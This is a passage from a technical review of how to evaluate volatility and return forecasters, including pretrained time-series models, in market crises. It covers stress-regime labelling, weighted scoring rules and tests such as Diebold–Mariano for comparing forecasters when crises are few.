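| TimesFM 2.5 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1.26 |
| Sundial | 1.01 | 1.00 | 1.02 | 1.30 |
| Moirai-MoE | 1.06 | 0.96 | 1.12 | 1.17 |
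| Moirai 2.0 | 1.03 | 1.00 | 1.08 | 1.41 |
| Chronos-Bolt, small | 1.05 | 1.01 | 1.03 | 1.30 |
| Chronos-Bolt, base | 1.07 | 1.01 | 1.03 | 1.28 |
| Toto | 1.12 | 1.37 | 1.09 | 1.16 |
| Lag-Llama | 1.27 | 2.75 | 1.13 | 0.92 |

In one-day-ahead forecasts, seven of the nine pretrained models did better against Log-HAR in 2020 than in 2019, so a crash doesn't automatically make a pretrained model fall behind. The other two, Toto and Lag-Llama, did much worse. In 22-day-ahead forecasts, however, seven models did worse in 2020 than in 2019, and Lag-Llama did best.

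The month-ahead results probably reflect forecasts that were generally too low more than learned patterns that stopped holding. Over the full sample, realized variance at the 22-day horizon exceeded Moirai 2.0's forecasts by 72% on average, Log-HAR's by 31% and Lag-Llama's by 19%. Under QLIKE, a model that usually forecasts too little volatility has its largest losses when volatility jumps. If so, Moirai 2.0's forecasts were also too low in 2019, but this added less to its QLIKE loss.

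Calendar years are a crude way to isolate stress. When Brini instead sorts days by the previous day's volatility, Tiny Time Mixers' advantage over Log-HAR in one-day-ahead forecasts comes from calm periods and disappears after volatile days. A simple average of the two models' forecasts keeps its advantage after volatile days.

### Learned return forecasters against zero

A forecast of zero is the natural benchmark for return forecasts. Rahimikia and colleagues collected daily returns in excess of the risk-free rate from 94 countries and regions, and ran their main tests on American shares from 2001 to 2023. Their main conventional model is CatBoost, an ensemble of decision trees. The table shows out-of-sample R-squared relative to the zero forecast, by the number of past days each model receives.

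| Model | 5 days | 21 days | 252 days | 512 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CatBoost | −0.25% | −0.04% | −0.03% | −0.03% |
| Chronos (large) as released | −46.86% | −23.84% | −2.49% | −1.37% |
| Chronos (large) with further training on returns | −17.02% | −2.30% | −1.85% | −1.89% |
| Chronos (small) trained only on returns | −3.18% | −1.43% | −0.65% | −0.59% |

An R-squared of −46.86% means the squared error was 1.47 times that of a zero forecast. Since hardly any forecast of daily returns does much better than a zero forecast, almost all of the additional 47% is excess error. When given short histories, the released model seems to extend recent moves, while daily returns tend to reverse. So trends that help forecast electricity demand or web traffic can mislead a model that forecasts returns, even in ordinary markets.

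A model with large squared errors can still rank shares usefully. Toto's forecasts were far too large, and its R-squared was −111%, but trading on its ranking of shares from best to worst was almost as profitable as trading on CatBoost's, before trading costs. The profits came mainly from small companies, whose shares are expensive to trade.

More training data helped some models, though not necessarily because it contained more crises. When the researchers added foreign returns and monthly company data, the R-squared of a small version of TimesFM rose by 13 percentage points at the 512-day setting. The gain was comparable when they replaced the company data with artificial series. CatBoost got slightly worse when they added foreign returns.

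The table averages 23 calendar years with equal weight, so it can't show whether the models fell further behind in 2008 or 2020.

### When the test may be in the training data

A foundation model released in 2025 may have trained on data from March 2020. If so, testing it on that month could make the crash look easier to forecast than it was, and the model's errors in the next crash would be larger than the test suggested. Developers of these models often don't publish the dates or full contents of their training data. Rahimikia and colleagues avoid the problem by training some models from scratch each year, so the ones that forecast March 2020 had trained only on data up to December 2019.

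To check for contamination, Brini uses the date each model's weight file last changed on Hugging Face, a site where developers publish models. The model can't have trained on data from after that date. If contamination had helped it, its losses should rise after that date relative to those of models that can't be contaminated. Brini uses the average loss of four econometric models as this control, since they are fitted only to the 1,000 days before each forecast.

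None of the 27 tests (nine models at three horizons) found a significant change. From January 2024, Chronos-Bolt and Moirai 2.0 did significantly worse at forecasting one day ahead, but the timing doesn't suggest contamination. Chronos-Bolt's file dates from November 2024, and its losses were worst before then. Finance and economics also make up about 1% or less of the training data wherever developers have published enough to calculate the share.

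The check is too weak to rule out contamination. The file date may be much later than the last training data, so the "before" period can include months the model never trained on. The "after" period is only 83 trading days for TimesFM 2.5. Tiny Time Mixers' one-day loss was 2% below Log-HAR's before the model's file date and slightly above Log-HAR's afterwards. This change is not significant against the control, but it is as large as the lead the check is meant to confirm.

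All nine file dates also fall in 2024 or 2025, so none of the tests can show whether a model had memorised March 2020. Later crises make cleaner tests, because the turmoil of April 2025 came after the file dates of five of the nine models and the sell-off of November 2026 came after all of them.

### A ranking model that failed in calm markets

A learned model can also fail without any market stress. Sanderink (2026), in *Per-Prediction Uncertainty Is Not a Regime Detector*, studies a model that ranks up to 100 AI-linked American shares by expected return relative to a Nasdaq-100 fund. Sanderink measures the model's success by the rank correlation between forecasts and outcomes, which is 1 for a perfect ordering and about 0 for a random one.

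At a horizon of 90 trading days, the median rank correlation from 2016 to 2023 was 0.21. The average correlation was about −0.07 in 2021, when investors rushed into "meme stocks" such as GameStop, and about zero in 2024, when the favourites among AI shares changed. Sanderink reports that neither failure came with a rise in volatility, although the GameStop episode in January 2021 did cause a brief spike in the errors of Boetti and Nunes's volatility forecasts.

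The model was weaker in turbulent markets but still useful. At 20 days, its median rank correlation was 0.18 when the VIX was in the lowest third of its range over the past year and 0.07 when the VIX was in the highest third. A rule that switched the model off whenever the VIX rose would have missed the two bad years and stopped the model during some good periods.

Sanderink trained a second model to predict how wrong each ranking would be, and it had some success at identifying the shares with the largest errors. A theorem in the paper shows why averaging these predicted errors across all shares may not reveal when the whole ranking model has stopped working.

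The predicted errors depend only on the inputs. In a pure concept shift, the inputs have the same distribution as before, so the predicted errors do too, and no average or other statistic of them can reveal the change. In the earlier example, a 2% fall gets the same predicted error whether shares tend to recover the next day or keep falling. More generally, the theorem limits how well any such warning can distinguish two equally likely regimes:

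$$\text{accuracy} \le \frac{1 + \delta}{2}$$

Here $\delta$ measures how much the distribution of the inputs differs between the regimes, from 0 for no difference to 1 for no overlap. If $\delta$ is 0.2, a warning is right at most 60% of the time. If $\delta$ is 0, no warning does better than a coin toss, and only realised outcomes can reveal the change. Sanderink credits the underlying idea to earlier research on data streams.

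A test on 10,000 small photographs shows the same contrast. The test scores each warning by the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen bad case as worse than a good one, so a score of 0.5 is no better than chance. The average predicted error scored 0.955 when the photographs were corrupted, which changes the inputs, but exactly 0.5 when only the labels changed.

For the shares, the corresponding average scored about 0.55 at identifying days when the ranking failed, and a rule based on the VIX scored 0.45. An index built mainly from the model's recent realised rank correlations scored 0.72 (95% confidence interval 0.67 to 0.78). Sanderink describes this index as a measure of persistence. Good and bad periods last for a while, and outcomes over overlapping 20-day periods resemble each other.

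Waiting for outcomes also delays warnings. A 20-day forecast made on 19 February 2020 could not be checked until 18 March, three sessions before the market reached its low. A monitor that uses partial results scored 0.80 and raised the alarm a median of 25 trading days earlier than the slower measure.

Detection didn't improve the strategy's return relative to its risk. The full set of controls, which included suspending trading when the index was low, reduced the Sharpe ratio (average return divided by volatility) from 2.7 to 1.9. The largest loss in the crisis periods shrank only from 7.4% to 6.7%.

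These results come from simulated trading on one group of shares, and Sanderink applied the same list of AI-related companies to every date, including years before some of them were known for AI. In the final 14-month test period, the ranking model's median 20-day rank correlation was 0.017, below the study's acceptance threshold of 0.04. The theorem doesn't depend on any of these results, but the detection scores may not carry over to a better model or a broader market.

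### Finding the cause of excess error

An evaluator can estimate the excess error by comparing the learned model with a simple one on the same days. The evaluator can then mark the days whose inputs fell outside the range of the training data available at the time, and average the losses separately for marked and unmarked days. With several inputs, each can be within its own range even when the combination is new, so it is better to mark days by their distance from the most similar training days.

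After that, the evaluator changes one thing at a time and forecasts the episode again, using only data from before it began. This is an invented record of a tree model's average QLIKE losses over 40 days of stress:

| Model | 10 days with unfamiliar inputs | 30 days with familiar inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Log-HAR | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| Tree model as used | 1.10 | 0.42 |
| Tree model that forecasts the change from today's volatility | 0.60 | 0.41 |
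| Tree model with two older crises in its training data | 0.65 | 0.33 |

The tree model's excess loss over Log-HAR is 10 × 0.60 + 30 × 0.12 = 9.6, of which 6.0 comes from the ten days with unfamiliar inputs. If the tree instead forecasts the change from today's volatility, it can predict levels outside the range of its training data. This removes 5.0 of that 6.0 without any new data, so the main problem on those days was how the model handled unfamiliar inputs.

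On the other 30 days, the new target hardly helps, but training on the older crises removes 2.7 of the 3.6, which suggests a lack of data. Training on the older crises also removes 4.5 of the 6.0 on the unfamiliar days, because it makes some of those inputs familiar. The two remedies therefore fix much of the same error, and adding their separate effects would count the shared part twice.

The remaining 0.9 on the familiar days could come from a changed relationship. If so, the model should be wrong in a consistent direction for inputs it used to handle well. Suppose the log of the ratio of realized to forecast variance averages 0 on similar days before the crisis and +0.2 on these 30 days, with a standard deviation of 0.8. The standard error is 0.8/√30, or about 0.15, so the evidence for a change is weak. Another option is to refit the model on the first half of the episode and test it on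 the second half, but this leaves even fewer days.

Changes in the patterns behind return forecasts take longer to detect. When today's and tomorrow's returns are equally volatile, the slope from regressing tomorrow's return on today's has a standard error of about $1/\sqrt{n}$ after $n$ days. If the slope changes from −0.1 to +0.1, as in the forced-selling example, the change reaches two standard errors only after about 100 days, while the S&P 500's entire fall in 2020 took 23 sessions.

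## Labelling regimes and scoring forecasts without bias

To compare forecast errors in calm and stressed markets, an evaluator first has to decide which days count as stressed. If the label depends on what happened that day, it tends to select the days on which forecasts failed, and even the best forecaster will look bad.

### Windows, recessions and the VIX

The simplest label is a calendar window named after an event, such as the COVID regime of Gnandi and colleagues. With a window, we can measure how much forecasters lost in an episode, but nobody could have applied it at the time. Boetti and Nunes instead start from their largest errors and name the event behind each. This is a good way to find out when a model failed, but the resulting dates can't also be used to test the model.

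Recession dates can be used to compare forecast errors when the economy is shrinking with errors when it is growing. A committee of the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), a private research organisation, sets these dates for the United States. NBER's *Business Cycle Dating* defines a recession as a significant decline in economic activity that spreads across the economy and lasts more than a few months. An extreme result on one criterion can make up for a weak one on another, so the committee counted the 2020 collapse as a recession even though it lasted only from February to April.

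The dates in NBER's *Business Cycle Dating Committee Announcements* imply that, since 2001, the committee has taken four to 20 months to announce the start or end of a recession. On 8 June 2020, it announced that a recession had begun in February, but its later dating shows that the recession had already ended by then.

Recessions are also a poor guide to market stress. The 128-month expansion that ended in February 2020 (NBER, *Business Cycle Dating Committee Announcement June 8, 2020*, 2020) included the volatility spikes of 2018.

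Evaluators can label each day by the previous day's VIX close, which is known before the outcome. This lets them measure how well forecasts do once option prices already signal stress. They often use round thresholds; *Aggregate Calibration Can Mask Stress-State Undercoverage* (Han and Lin, 2026) uses 20 and 30. However, this label misses the start of a crisis. In 2020 the VIX first closed above 30 on 27 February, so the first stress day was 28 February, by which time the S&P 500 had already lost 12%. The day of the 5 November 2026 sell-off would count as calm, because the VIX was still low that morning.

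Small changes in the threshold can also change how a day is labelled. The VIX closed at 30.02 the day before the 6.0% fall of 4 April 2025, so 4 April would count as stress with a threshold of 30 but not with 31.

### Filtered and smoothed probabilities

A Markov-switching model, which James Hamilton introduced to economics in 1989, estimates the regime from returns. It assumes that the market is always in one of a few hidden states, each with its own volatility, and that the chance of switching depends only on the current state. The model estimates the probability that the market is in each state.

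Suppose volatility is 1% in the calm state and 3% in the stress state. A calm market turns stressed with a probability of 1% a day, and a stressed one turns calm with a probability of 5%. If $q_{t-1}$ is the probability of stress on the evening of day $t-1$, the predicted probability for the next day is

$$p_t = 0.95\,q_{t-1} + 0.01\,(1 - q_{t-1})$$

After the day's return $r_t$, Bayes' rule turns this into the filtered probability

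$$q_t = \frac{p_t f_S(r_t)}{p_t f_S(r_t) + (1-p_t) f_C(r_t)}$$

where $f_S$ and $f_C$ are the densities of returns in stress and calm. The smoothed probability also uses the returns on later days. The table starts from a market that is certainly calm and assumes normal returns with a mean of zero.

| Day | Return | Predicted, evening before | Filtered, same evening | Smoothed, after day 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
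| 1 | −0.5% | 1% | 0.4% | 18% |
| 2 | −2.5% | 1% | 7% | 67% |
| 3 | +0.8% | 7% | 3% | 77% |
| 4 | −4.0% | 4% | 95% | 99.6% |
| 5 | +3.0% | 90% | 99.4% | 99.4% |

Day 3 looked calm at the time, but its smoothed probability of stress is 77% because large moves followed and stress usually lasts for weeks. If a probability above 50% counts as stress, the stress regime starts on day 2 with smoothed probabilities, day 4 with filtered ones and day 5 with predicted ones.

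Smoothed probabilities are the best of the three for dating a turbulent spell afterwards, but they use future data. Filtered probabilities don't, but a day's filtered probability is still the wrong label for judging a forecast of that day's return, because it is calculated using that return. On day 4, the return that the forecaster had to predict raised the filtered probability from 4% to 95%. The predicted probability avoids this problem.

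Future data can also leak in through the model's parameters. If an evaluator estimates the two volatilities on a sample that includes March 2020, even the predicted probabilities for February depend on the crash. The dispute over "Pockets of Predictability", a study of short spells in which returns seem forecastable, concerns a similar leak.

The two-state assumption is open to doubt. Gnandi and colleagues decided against a Markov-switching model partly because it assumes abrupt changes between a few states, while markets may reprice gradually and at different times in different sectors.

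### The forecaster's dilemma

Asking who saw a crash coming, as people do afterwards, is a bad way to choose a forecaster. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) shows that if forecasters are judged only on disasters, "always predicting calamity becomes a worthwhile strategy".

Suppose daily returns are normally distributed with a mean of zero and a volatility of 1%. One forecaster predicts zero every day, which is the correct forecast of the mean. A second forecaster predicts −3% every day.

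| Forecast | Mean squared error, all days | Mean squared error, days with a return below −2% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 5.7 |
| −3% | 10.0 | 0.5 |

The second forecaster is useless, but on days with returns below −2%, about one in 44, her squared error is less than a tenth of the correct forecaster's. The average return on those days is −2.4%, so a forecast of −3% is close. Nobody could know in advance which days those would be.

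Selection by size distorts volatility forecasts as well. If the forecast distribution is exactly right, the standardised error $z$ is a standard normal variable and its mean square over all days is 1. Among the 4.6% of days on which it exceeds two in either direction, the mean square is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[z^2 \,\middle|\, |z| > 2\right] = 1 + \frac{2\,\varphi(2)}{\Phi(-2)} = 1 + \frac{2 \times 0.0540}{0.0228} \approx 5.7$$

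where $\varphi$ and $\Phi$ are the standard normal density and distribution function. An evaluator who saw only these days would conclude that the volatility forecasts were too low by a factor of √5.7, or 2.4. A forecaster who always multiplied the true variance by 5.7 would beat the correct one there, with an average QLIKE (measured against squared returns) that is 3.0 lower. Over all days, hers would be 0.9 higher.

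A forecaster with some skill can still score worse than a biased one when only extreme outcomes are counted. In a simulation by Lerch and colleagues, one forecaster knows the part of the outcome that accounts for a third of its variance, and another adds a constant 2.5 to the same forecast. Their mean squared errors are 0.67 and 6.96 over all outcomes, but 2.12 and 1.61 on the largest 5%. If the predictable part is large enough, the better forecaster scores better on the extremes too. Daily returns are nearly unpredictable, so the dilemma is close to its worst for them.

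The same thing happens with real forecasts. Lerch and colleagues compared four models of American economic growth and inflation from 1985 to 2011. Over all quarters, a model whose coefficients and volatility change over time performed best. When they scored only the roughly 10% of quarters with the lowest growth, a simpler model with constant volatility performed best. When they scored only the quarters with the highest inflation, all four models appeared to forecast the current quarter less accurately than a quarter a year away, which makes little sense.

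### What errors in the COVID-19 crash can show

People remember February to April 2020 because prices moved so much, so a window around those months will contain large errors for any return forecaster. Choosing the window afterwards can raise the measured error even if volatility never changes and the forecasts are as good as possible. In that case, the month with the largest squared returns out of 120 would typically have nearly twice the average squared error, and therefore an RMSE about 40% above normal.

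That is far less than the 2.7-fold rise for SPY in the COVID regime of Gnandi and colleagues. Volatility did rise, though picking a window in hindsight exaggerates the increase. But higher volatility raises the errors of good and bad return forecasters alike, so the errors in that window show what users lost but can't establish that the model was at fault.

Comparing two forecasters inside the window does not fix this. The S&P 500 took 23 sessions to fall from its record close to its low, with an average daily return of −1.7%. A forecaster who predicted −1.7% every day would have had an R-squared of about 10% against a forecast of zero, which is very high for daily returns. Repeated for a year, the same forecast would have implied that the index would lose 99% of its value.

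### Labels that nobody can game

A scoring rule is proper if a forecaster minimises her expected penalty by stating what she really believes. For a penalty $S(F, y)$ on a forecast distribution $F$ and an outcome $y$, this means

$$\mathbb{E}_G\,S(G, Y) \le \mathbb{E}_G\,S(F, Y)$$

for every $F$ and every true distribution $G$. For single-number forecasts, the matching term is a consistent loss. Squared error is consistent for the mean, absolute error for the median, and QLIKE for the expected variance.

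Scoring only some outcomes destroys this property. In 2011 Tilmann Gneiting and Roopesh Ranjan showed that if an evaluator multiplies a proper score by a weight $w(y)$ that depends on the outcome, the best forecast is no longer the true density $g$ but

$$f(y) = \frac{w(y)\,g(y)}{\int w(z)\,g(z)\,dz}$$

If the weight is one for returns below −2% and zero otherwise, a forecaster scores best by reporting the true density with everything above −2% cut off, which means forecasting a crash with certainty every day.

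A label fixed before the forecast has no such effect. Let $h_t$ be one if the VIX closed at 30 or above on day $t$ and zero otherwise. Then

$$\mathbb{E}\left[h_t\,S(F_t, Y_{t+1})\right] = \mathbb{E}\left[h_t\,\mathbb{E}_t\,S(F_t, Y_{t+1})\right]$$

The inner expectation is smallest when $F_t$ is the true conditional distribution, and multiplying it by a known zero or one does not change that.

A GARCH forecaster who doesn't use the VIX may still do badly on high-VIX days, but that error comes from missing information, not from biased scoring.

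The label should not depend on the forecasts under comparison either. Taggart (2021), in *Evaluation of point forecasts for extreme events using consistent scoring functions*, imagines a weather agency that compares two rainfall forecasters, A and B, on wet days only. B sees A's forecast first. If the agency scores only hours for which either forecast is at least 20 mm, B can raise a forecast to 20 mm whenever that seems likely to beat A's. If it scores only hours for which A forecasts at least 20 mm, A can avoid the comparison by forecasting 19.9 mm. An evaluator who defines stress by one forecaster's own volatility forecast likewise gives that forecaster some control over which days count, whereas one who uses the VIX does not.

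### Scores that emphasise large losses

A label known beforehand leaves out the first day of most crises. To put more weight on large losses without this gap, an evaluator can score every day but weight parts of the forecast distribution. One such score builds on the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS). For each possible return $z$, it compares the forecast probability of a return at or below $z$ with what happened. Gneiting and Ranjan's threshold-weighted version is

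$$\text{twCRPS}(F, y) = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} w(z)\left(F(z) - \mathbf{1}\{y \le z\}\right)^2 dz$$

where $\mathbf{1}\{\cdot\}$ is one if the statement in the brackets is true and zero otherwise. The weight now depends on $z$ and not on the outcome, so the score stays proper. For large losses, $w(z)$ can be one below −2% and zero above, or fall smoothly from one to zero.

Cees Diks, Valentyn Panchenko and Dick van Dijk proposed two alternatives in 2011, both based on the forecast density $f$. The conditional likelihood score is

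$$\text{CL}(f, y) = -w(y)\,\ln\frac{f(y)}{\int w(z) f(z)\,dz}$$

and the censored likelihood score is

$$\text{CSL}(f, y) = -w(y)\ln f(y) - (1 - w(y))\ln\left(1 - \int w(z) f(z)\,dz\right)$$

With a weight of one below −2%, the integral is the forecast probability of a crash. The conditional score is zero on every ordinary day, and on crash days the only part of the forecast that affects it is how severe the forecaster expected a crash to be. Two forecasters who put the chance of a crash at 1% and 20% could therefore get the same score. The censored score also penalises forecasters on ordinary days for the crash probability they gave.

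These are the average censored scores in the earlier example, if both forecasters state a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1%.

| | Correct forecast, centred on 0 | Forecast centred on −3% |
|---|---|---|
| Days with a return below −2% | 3.79 | 1.17 |
| All other days | 0.02 | 1.84 |
| All days | 0.11 | 1.83 |

The second forecaster gave a crash a probability of 84% every time, so she still scores better on crash days but worse on all the others.

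These scores need a full forecast distribution, while many forecasters publish a single number. Taggart splits squared error into parts that each emphasise one range of outcomes and each remain consistent for the mean. For a forecast $x$, an outcome $y$ and the range below a threshold $a$, the part is

$$S_a(x, y) = (y-a)^2\,\mathbf{1}\{y<a\} - (x-a)^2\,\mathbf{1}\{x<a\} - 2(y-x)(x-a)\,\mathbf{1}\{x<a\}$$

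When $a$ is −2% and the return is −5%, a forecast of zero scores 9 and a forecast of −3% scores 4. If the return is zero, the forecast of zero scores 0 and the forecast of −3% scores 5. Over all days in the example, the average scores are 0.006 for zero and 5.0 for −3%, so the correct forecast, zero, scores much better.

The split can show differences between forecasters that are not visible in the overall error. In one of Taggart's simulations, two forecasters have mean squared errors of 4.14 and 4.02, a difference that could be due to chance. Their scores are 3.53 and 1.36 for the range above 10, and 0.61 and 2.65 for the range below 10. The second forecaster is therefore better for users who care about high values, and the first is better for those who care about low values.

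This method is of little use for daily returns, though. If $x$ is above $a$, the last two terms vanish and the score no longer depends on the forecast. Sensible forecasts of daily returns are never below −2%, so all sensible forecasters get the same score. The method works much better for volatility forecasts, because those reach crisis levels. Taggart's result also covers QLIKE, which an evaluator could split at a daily volatility of, say, 3%.

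The dilemma also affects checks of whether a forecast distribution is right. A common check takes the forecast probability of a return at or below the actual one. If the forecasts are right, these values are spread evenly between zero and one. On days with large losses, however, they are all small, even for a perfect forecaster. *Weighted verification tools to evaluate univariate and multivariate forecasts for high-impact weather* (Allen, Bhend and colleagues, 2022) rescales them. For returns below −2%, the rescaled value is $F(y)/F(-2\%)$, which should again be spread evenly. A return of −2.5% in the example gives 0.0062/0.0228, or 0.27. This tests only the forecast severity of large losses, so the evaluator also has to check whether they occurred as often as forecast.

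### Do weighted scores detect better forecasts?

Lerch and colleagues doubt that weighted scores make it much easier to tell good forecasters from bad ones. In their simulation, a forecaster who knows part of the outcome has an average CRPS of 0.46, compared with 0.57 for one who knows nothing. When the score counts only thresholds above the 95th percentile, their averages are 0.018 and 0.019.

The Neyman–Pearson lemma also gives a theoretical reason not to weight the scores, because weighting discards some of the evidence. If one of two forecast distributions is the true one and the observations are independent, the most powerful test compares the likelihoods of all the data, which amounts to comparing the forecasts' unweighted logarithmic scores.

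A worse forecaster can get a better weighted score when the sample contains no extreme outcome. Suppose the true chance of a crash is 1% a day. One forecaster says 1% and another says 0.1%. There is a 37% chance that 100 days will pass without a crash, and in that case the second forecaster gets the better censored score. In a simulation with heavy-tailed outcomes, Lerch and colleagues found that such mistakes became more common as they raised the threshold. A short, calm test period is therefore a poor basis for judging crash forecasts.

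Holzmann and Klar (2017), in *Weighted scoring rules and hypothesis testing*, reply that these simulations leave out the case weighted scores are designed for. A risk manager may care only about losses and accept a forecaster who predicts gains poorly, but an unweighted score combines accuracy on both. They prove that, for independent observations and when only the chosen range of outcomes matters, the censored likelihood score gives the most powerful one-sided test among weighted scores that ignore the shape of the forecast outside that range.

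They illustrate the point with GARCH forecasts of S&P 500 returns on 1,505 days up to the end of 2016. One version assumes normal shocks and the other a heavier-tailed Student t distribution. The unweighted logarithmic score favours the t version, with a test statistic of 3.31, where values beyond about 2 in either direction are hard to attribute to chance. For losses of more than 1%, the censored score also favours the t version, at 2.61. For gains of more than 1%, it leans towards the normal version, at −1.77, a difference that the overall score does not show.

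The unweighted score is usually better for judging which forecast is closer to the truth overall, and a weighted score is better if only large losses matter. In Holzmann and Klar's example, 12% of the days had losses of more than 1%, but at a threshold of −4%, almost no days would be left to compare. Most of those would come from a few clustered episodes, which breaks the assumption of independence.

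### Choosing labels and scores in advance

An evaluator who already knows what happened in March 2020 can't choose blindly, but she can settle the following before calculating any errors.

1. Decide whether the aim is to describe losses or to judge the forecaster. A window chosen afterwards is good enough for the first purpose only.
2. To judge the forecaster, take the label from a source that no forecaster controls, such as the previous day's VIX. Fix a main threshold and two alternatives, and use earlier data to check how many separate episodes each would produce.
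3. If the label comes from a Markov-switching model, estimate the model only on data from before each forecast and use the predicted probability.
4. Match the loss to the forecast: squared error for a mean, QLIKE for a variance, and the CRPS or the logarithmic score for a full distribution.
5. If large losses matter most, add one weighted score, with a threshold that returns have crossed at least a few dozen times in earlier data.
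6. Name the benchmark, and score it on exactly the same days.
7. Write all this down with a date, and then publish every result, including the unweighted score over all days and the results for the alternative thresholds.

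## Testing a difference between regimes when crises are few

Suppose forecaster B had smaller losses than forecaster A on the days the evaluator labelled as stress. A few lucky days could explain the difference. A test compares B's lead with how much that lead would vary by chance, and when crises are few, it is easy to greatly underestimate that variation.

### The Diebold–Mariano test

Francis Diebold and Roberto Mariano proposed the standard test in 1995. It needs only the two series of losses, so it works even if nobody knows how the forecasters reached their forecasts. Each day's loss difference is

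$$d_t = L(e_{A,t}) - L(e_{B,t})$$

which is positive when B did better. The null hypothesis is that the expected difference is zero. The statistic divides the average difference over $T$ days by its standard error:

$$DM = \frac{\bar d}{\hat\sigma/\sqrt{T}}, \qquad \hat\sigma^2 = \hat\gamma_0 + 2\sum_{l=1}^{M}\frac{M-l}{M}\,\hat\gamma_l$$

Here $\hat\gamma_l$ is the covariance between loss differences $l$ days apart, and the evaluator chooses $M$. The evaluator rejects the null at the 5% level if the statistic is above 1.96 or below −1.96.

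The best possible forecasts $h$ days ahead have errors that are correlated for at most $h-1$ days, so evaluators often include only $h-1$ lags when they estimate the long-run variance of the loss differences. Brini, for example, uses $h-1$ lags, or one lag for one-day-ahead forecasts. But a forecaster who reacts slowly in a crisis can trail a rival for weeks, which keeps the loss differences correlated for longer. If loss differences on consecutive days have a correlation of 0.9 that fades geometrically, an estimate with one lag includes only a tenth of the long-run variance, and the test statistic is about three times too large.

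### Days and episodes

Suppose B's lead in stress averages 5 units of loss, with a standard deviation of 10. The record has 156 stress days in 13 episodes, which we could also group into three major crises.

| What counts as one observation | Number | Standard error | t | Needed at the 5% level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A day | 156 | 0.80 | 6.2 | 1.98 |
| An episode | 13 | 2.77 | 1.8 | 2.18 |
| A major crisis | 3 | 5.77 | 0.9 | 4.30 |

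The rows are comparable only if the standard deviation is 10 for single days, episode averages and crisis averages alike. That requires the loss difference to be the same every day within each episode or crisis. The episodes or crises must also be equally long and independent of each other.

Real loss differences vary within an episode, so the correct t lies between the values in the rows. If two days in the same 12-day episode have a correlation of 0.3 and the episodes are independent, the 156 days carry about as much information as 36 independent days, and t is 3.0. But the evaluator has to estimate this correlation from the same few episodes.

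Unequal lengths make matters worse. If one episode lasts 96 days and the other 12 last five days each, the long one dominates any average over days. With perfect correlation within episodes, the effective number of episodes is

$$\frac{156^2}{96^2 + 12 \times 5^2} = 2.6$$

and t falls to 0.8. Giving each episode equal weight avoids this, but it answers a different question, about the typical episode instead of the typical stress day.

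The count also depends on when one episode ends and the next begins. If the VIX drops below 30 for two days and then rises back above it, most people would call that one episode. A simple rule is to merge stress spells that are less than a month apart. The evaluator should choose the gap before looking at the losses.

### Does the lead depend on the regime?

Giacomini and White (2006), in *Tests of Conditional Predictive Ability*, ask whether information available at the time of the forecast predicts which forecaster will do better. Their null hypothesis is $\mathbb{E}_t[d_{t+1}] = 0$. The evaluator picks one or more variables $h_t$ that were known in advance, such as a stress label from the previous day's VIX, and calculates

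$$T\,\bar Z'\,\hat\Omega^{-1}\bar Z, \qquad Z_{t+1} = h_t\, d_{t+1}$$

where $\hat\Omega$ is the estimated variance of $Z$. Under the null, this follows a chi-squared distribution with as many degrees of freedom as there are variables.

If $h_t$ contains only a constant, the test statistic is the square of the Diebold–Mariano statistic. If it contains only the stress label, the test checks whether one forecaster leads in stress. If it contains one label for calm and one for stress, the test checks both regimes jointly, and a lead in either can cause a rejection.

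None of these versions shows that the lead changed. Suppose B leads by 1 in calm markets, with a standard error of 0.3, and by 5 in stress, with the table's standard error of 2.77. The t-statistics are 3.3 and 1.8, so B's lead is significant only in calm markets, even though the estimated lead is five times as large in stress. The right test is of the difference between the two leads, which is 4 with a standard error of 2.8. The t-statistic is 1.4, so the data don't show a change in either direction. Deep and colleagues report larger gains in some stressed regimes but don't test the difference between regimes.

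Under squared error, B's lead grows with volatility even if B's relative skill stays the same, so QLIKE or standardised errors are better for testing a difference between regimes.

Giacomini and White also propose a rule for choosing between forecasters. If the test rejects the null hypothesis, the evaluator uses current information to predict the next difference in losses and chooses the forecaster with the smaller predicted loss.

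*Can Two Forecasts Have the Same Conditional Expected Accuracy?* objects that the null can't hold when forecasters estimate their models on a rolling window, and often fails even without estimation. It is easy to see why the null is so demanding under squared error. For forecasts $f_A$ and $f_B$ and a true conditional mean $\mu_t$,

$$\mathbb{E}_t[d_{t+1}] = (f_A - f_B)(f_A + f_B - 2\mu_t)$$

This is zero only if the forecasts are identical or the true mean lies exactly halfway between them, and nobody should expect that every day. A weaker and more plausible null is that average losses over all stress days are equal, and the statistic tests this null when there is a single stress label.

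### The fluctuation test and short crises

The fluctuation test that Raffaella Giacomini and Barbara Rossi published in 2010 does not require regime labels. Its null hypothesis is that the two forecasters have equal expected losses at every date. The evaluator calculates the Diebold–Mariano statistic over a rolling window and takes the largest absolute value. When the window is 30% of the sample, the 5% critical value is 3.01 instead of the usual 1.96, because the largest of many statistics is more likely to be high by chance than a single one.

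In Brini's comparison, most rolling statistics against Log-HAR stayed inside these limits. Only Lag-Llama was significantly worse than Log-HAR for long stretches, at the one-day and five-day horizons. Tiny Time Mixers was ahead of Log-HAR on nearly every date at those horizons, but never significantly.

For Brini's shares, the window is about 529 days, while the S&P 500's fall in 2020 took 23 sessions. Suppose B leads by $a$ on each of those 23 days and by nothing on the others, and daily loss differences are independent with standard deviation $s$. The statistic for a window that includes the crash is then about

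$$\frac{23a/529}{s/\sqrt{529}} = \frac{a}{s}$$

so B would need a lead of three standard deviations on every day of the crash. Even this is too optimistic, because the crash also raises the estimated variance. If the standard error fully allows for the correlation within the crash, the statistic stays near 1 however large the lead is, because the whole lead comes from one event.

The fluctuation test is therefore best suited to slow, lasting changes. *Comparing predictive ability in presence of instability over a very short time (2024)* confirms that both this test and the Diebold–Mariano test lose power when instability is brief, and recommends tests for local breaks or extreme values instead. One of these, MAX, compares the most extreme value in the first three quarters of 2020 with the most extreme in the 80 quarters from 2000 to 2019. If all 83 quarters were interchangeable, the most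 extreme value would fall in the three 2020 quarters with probability 3/83, or 3.6%, which matches the false positive rate in the paper.

Days in financial markets aren't interchangeable, because volatility clusters and loss differences usually grow as volatility rises. A MAX test on squared errors could reject for that reason alone. A rejection would show only that 2020 was unusual, not which forecaster will do better in the next crisis.

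### Searching for the threshold

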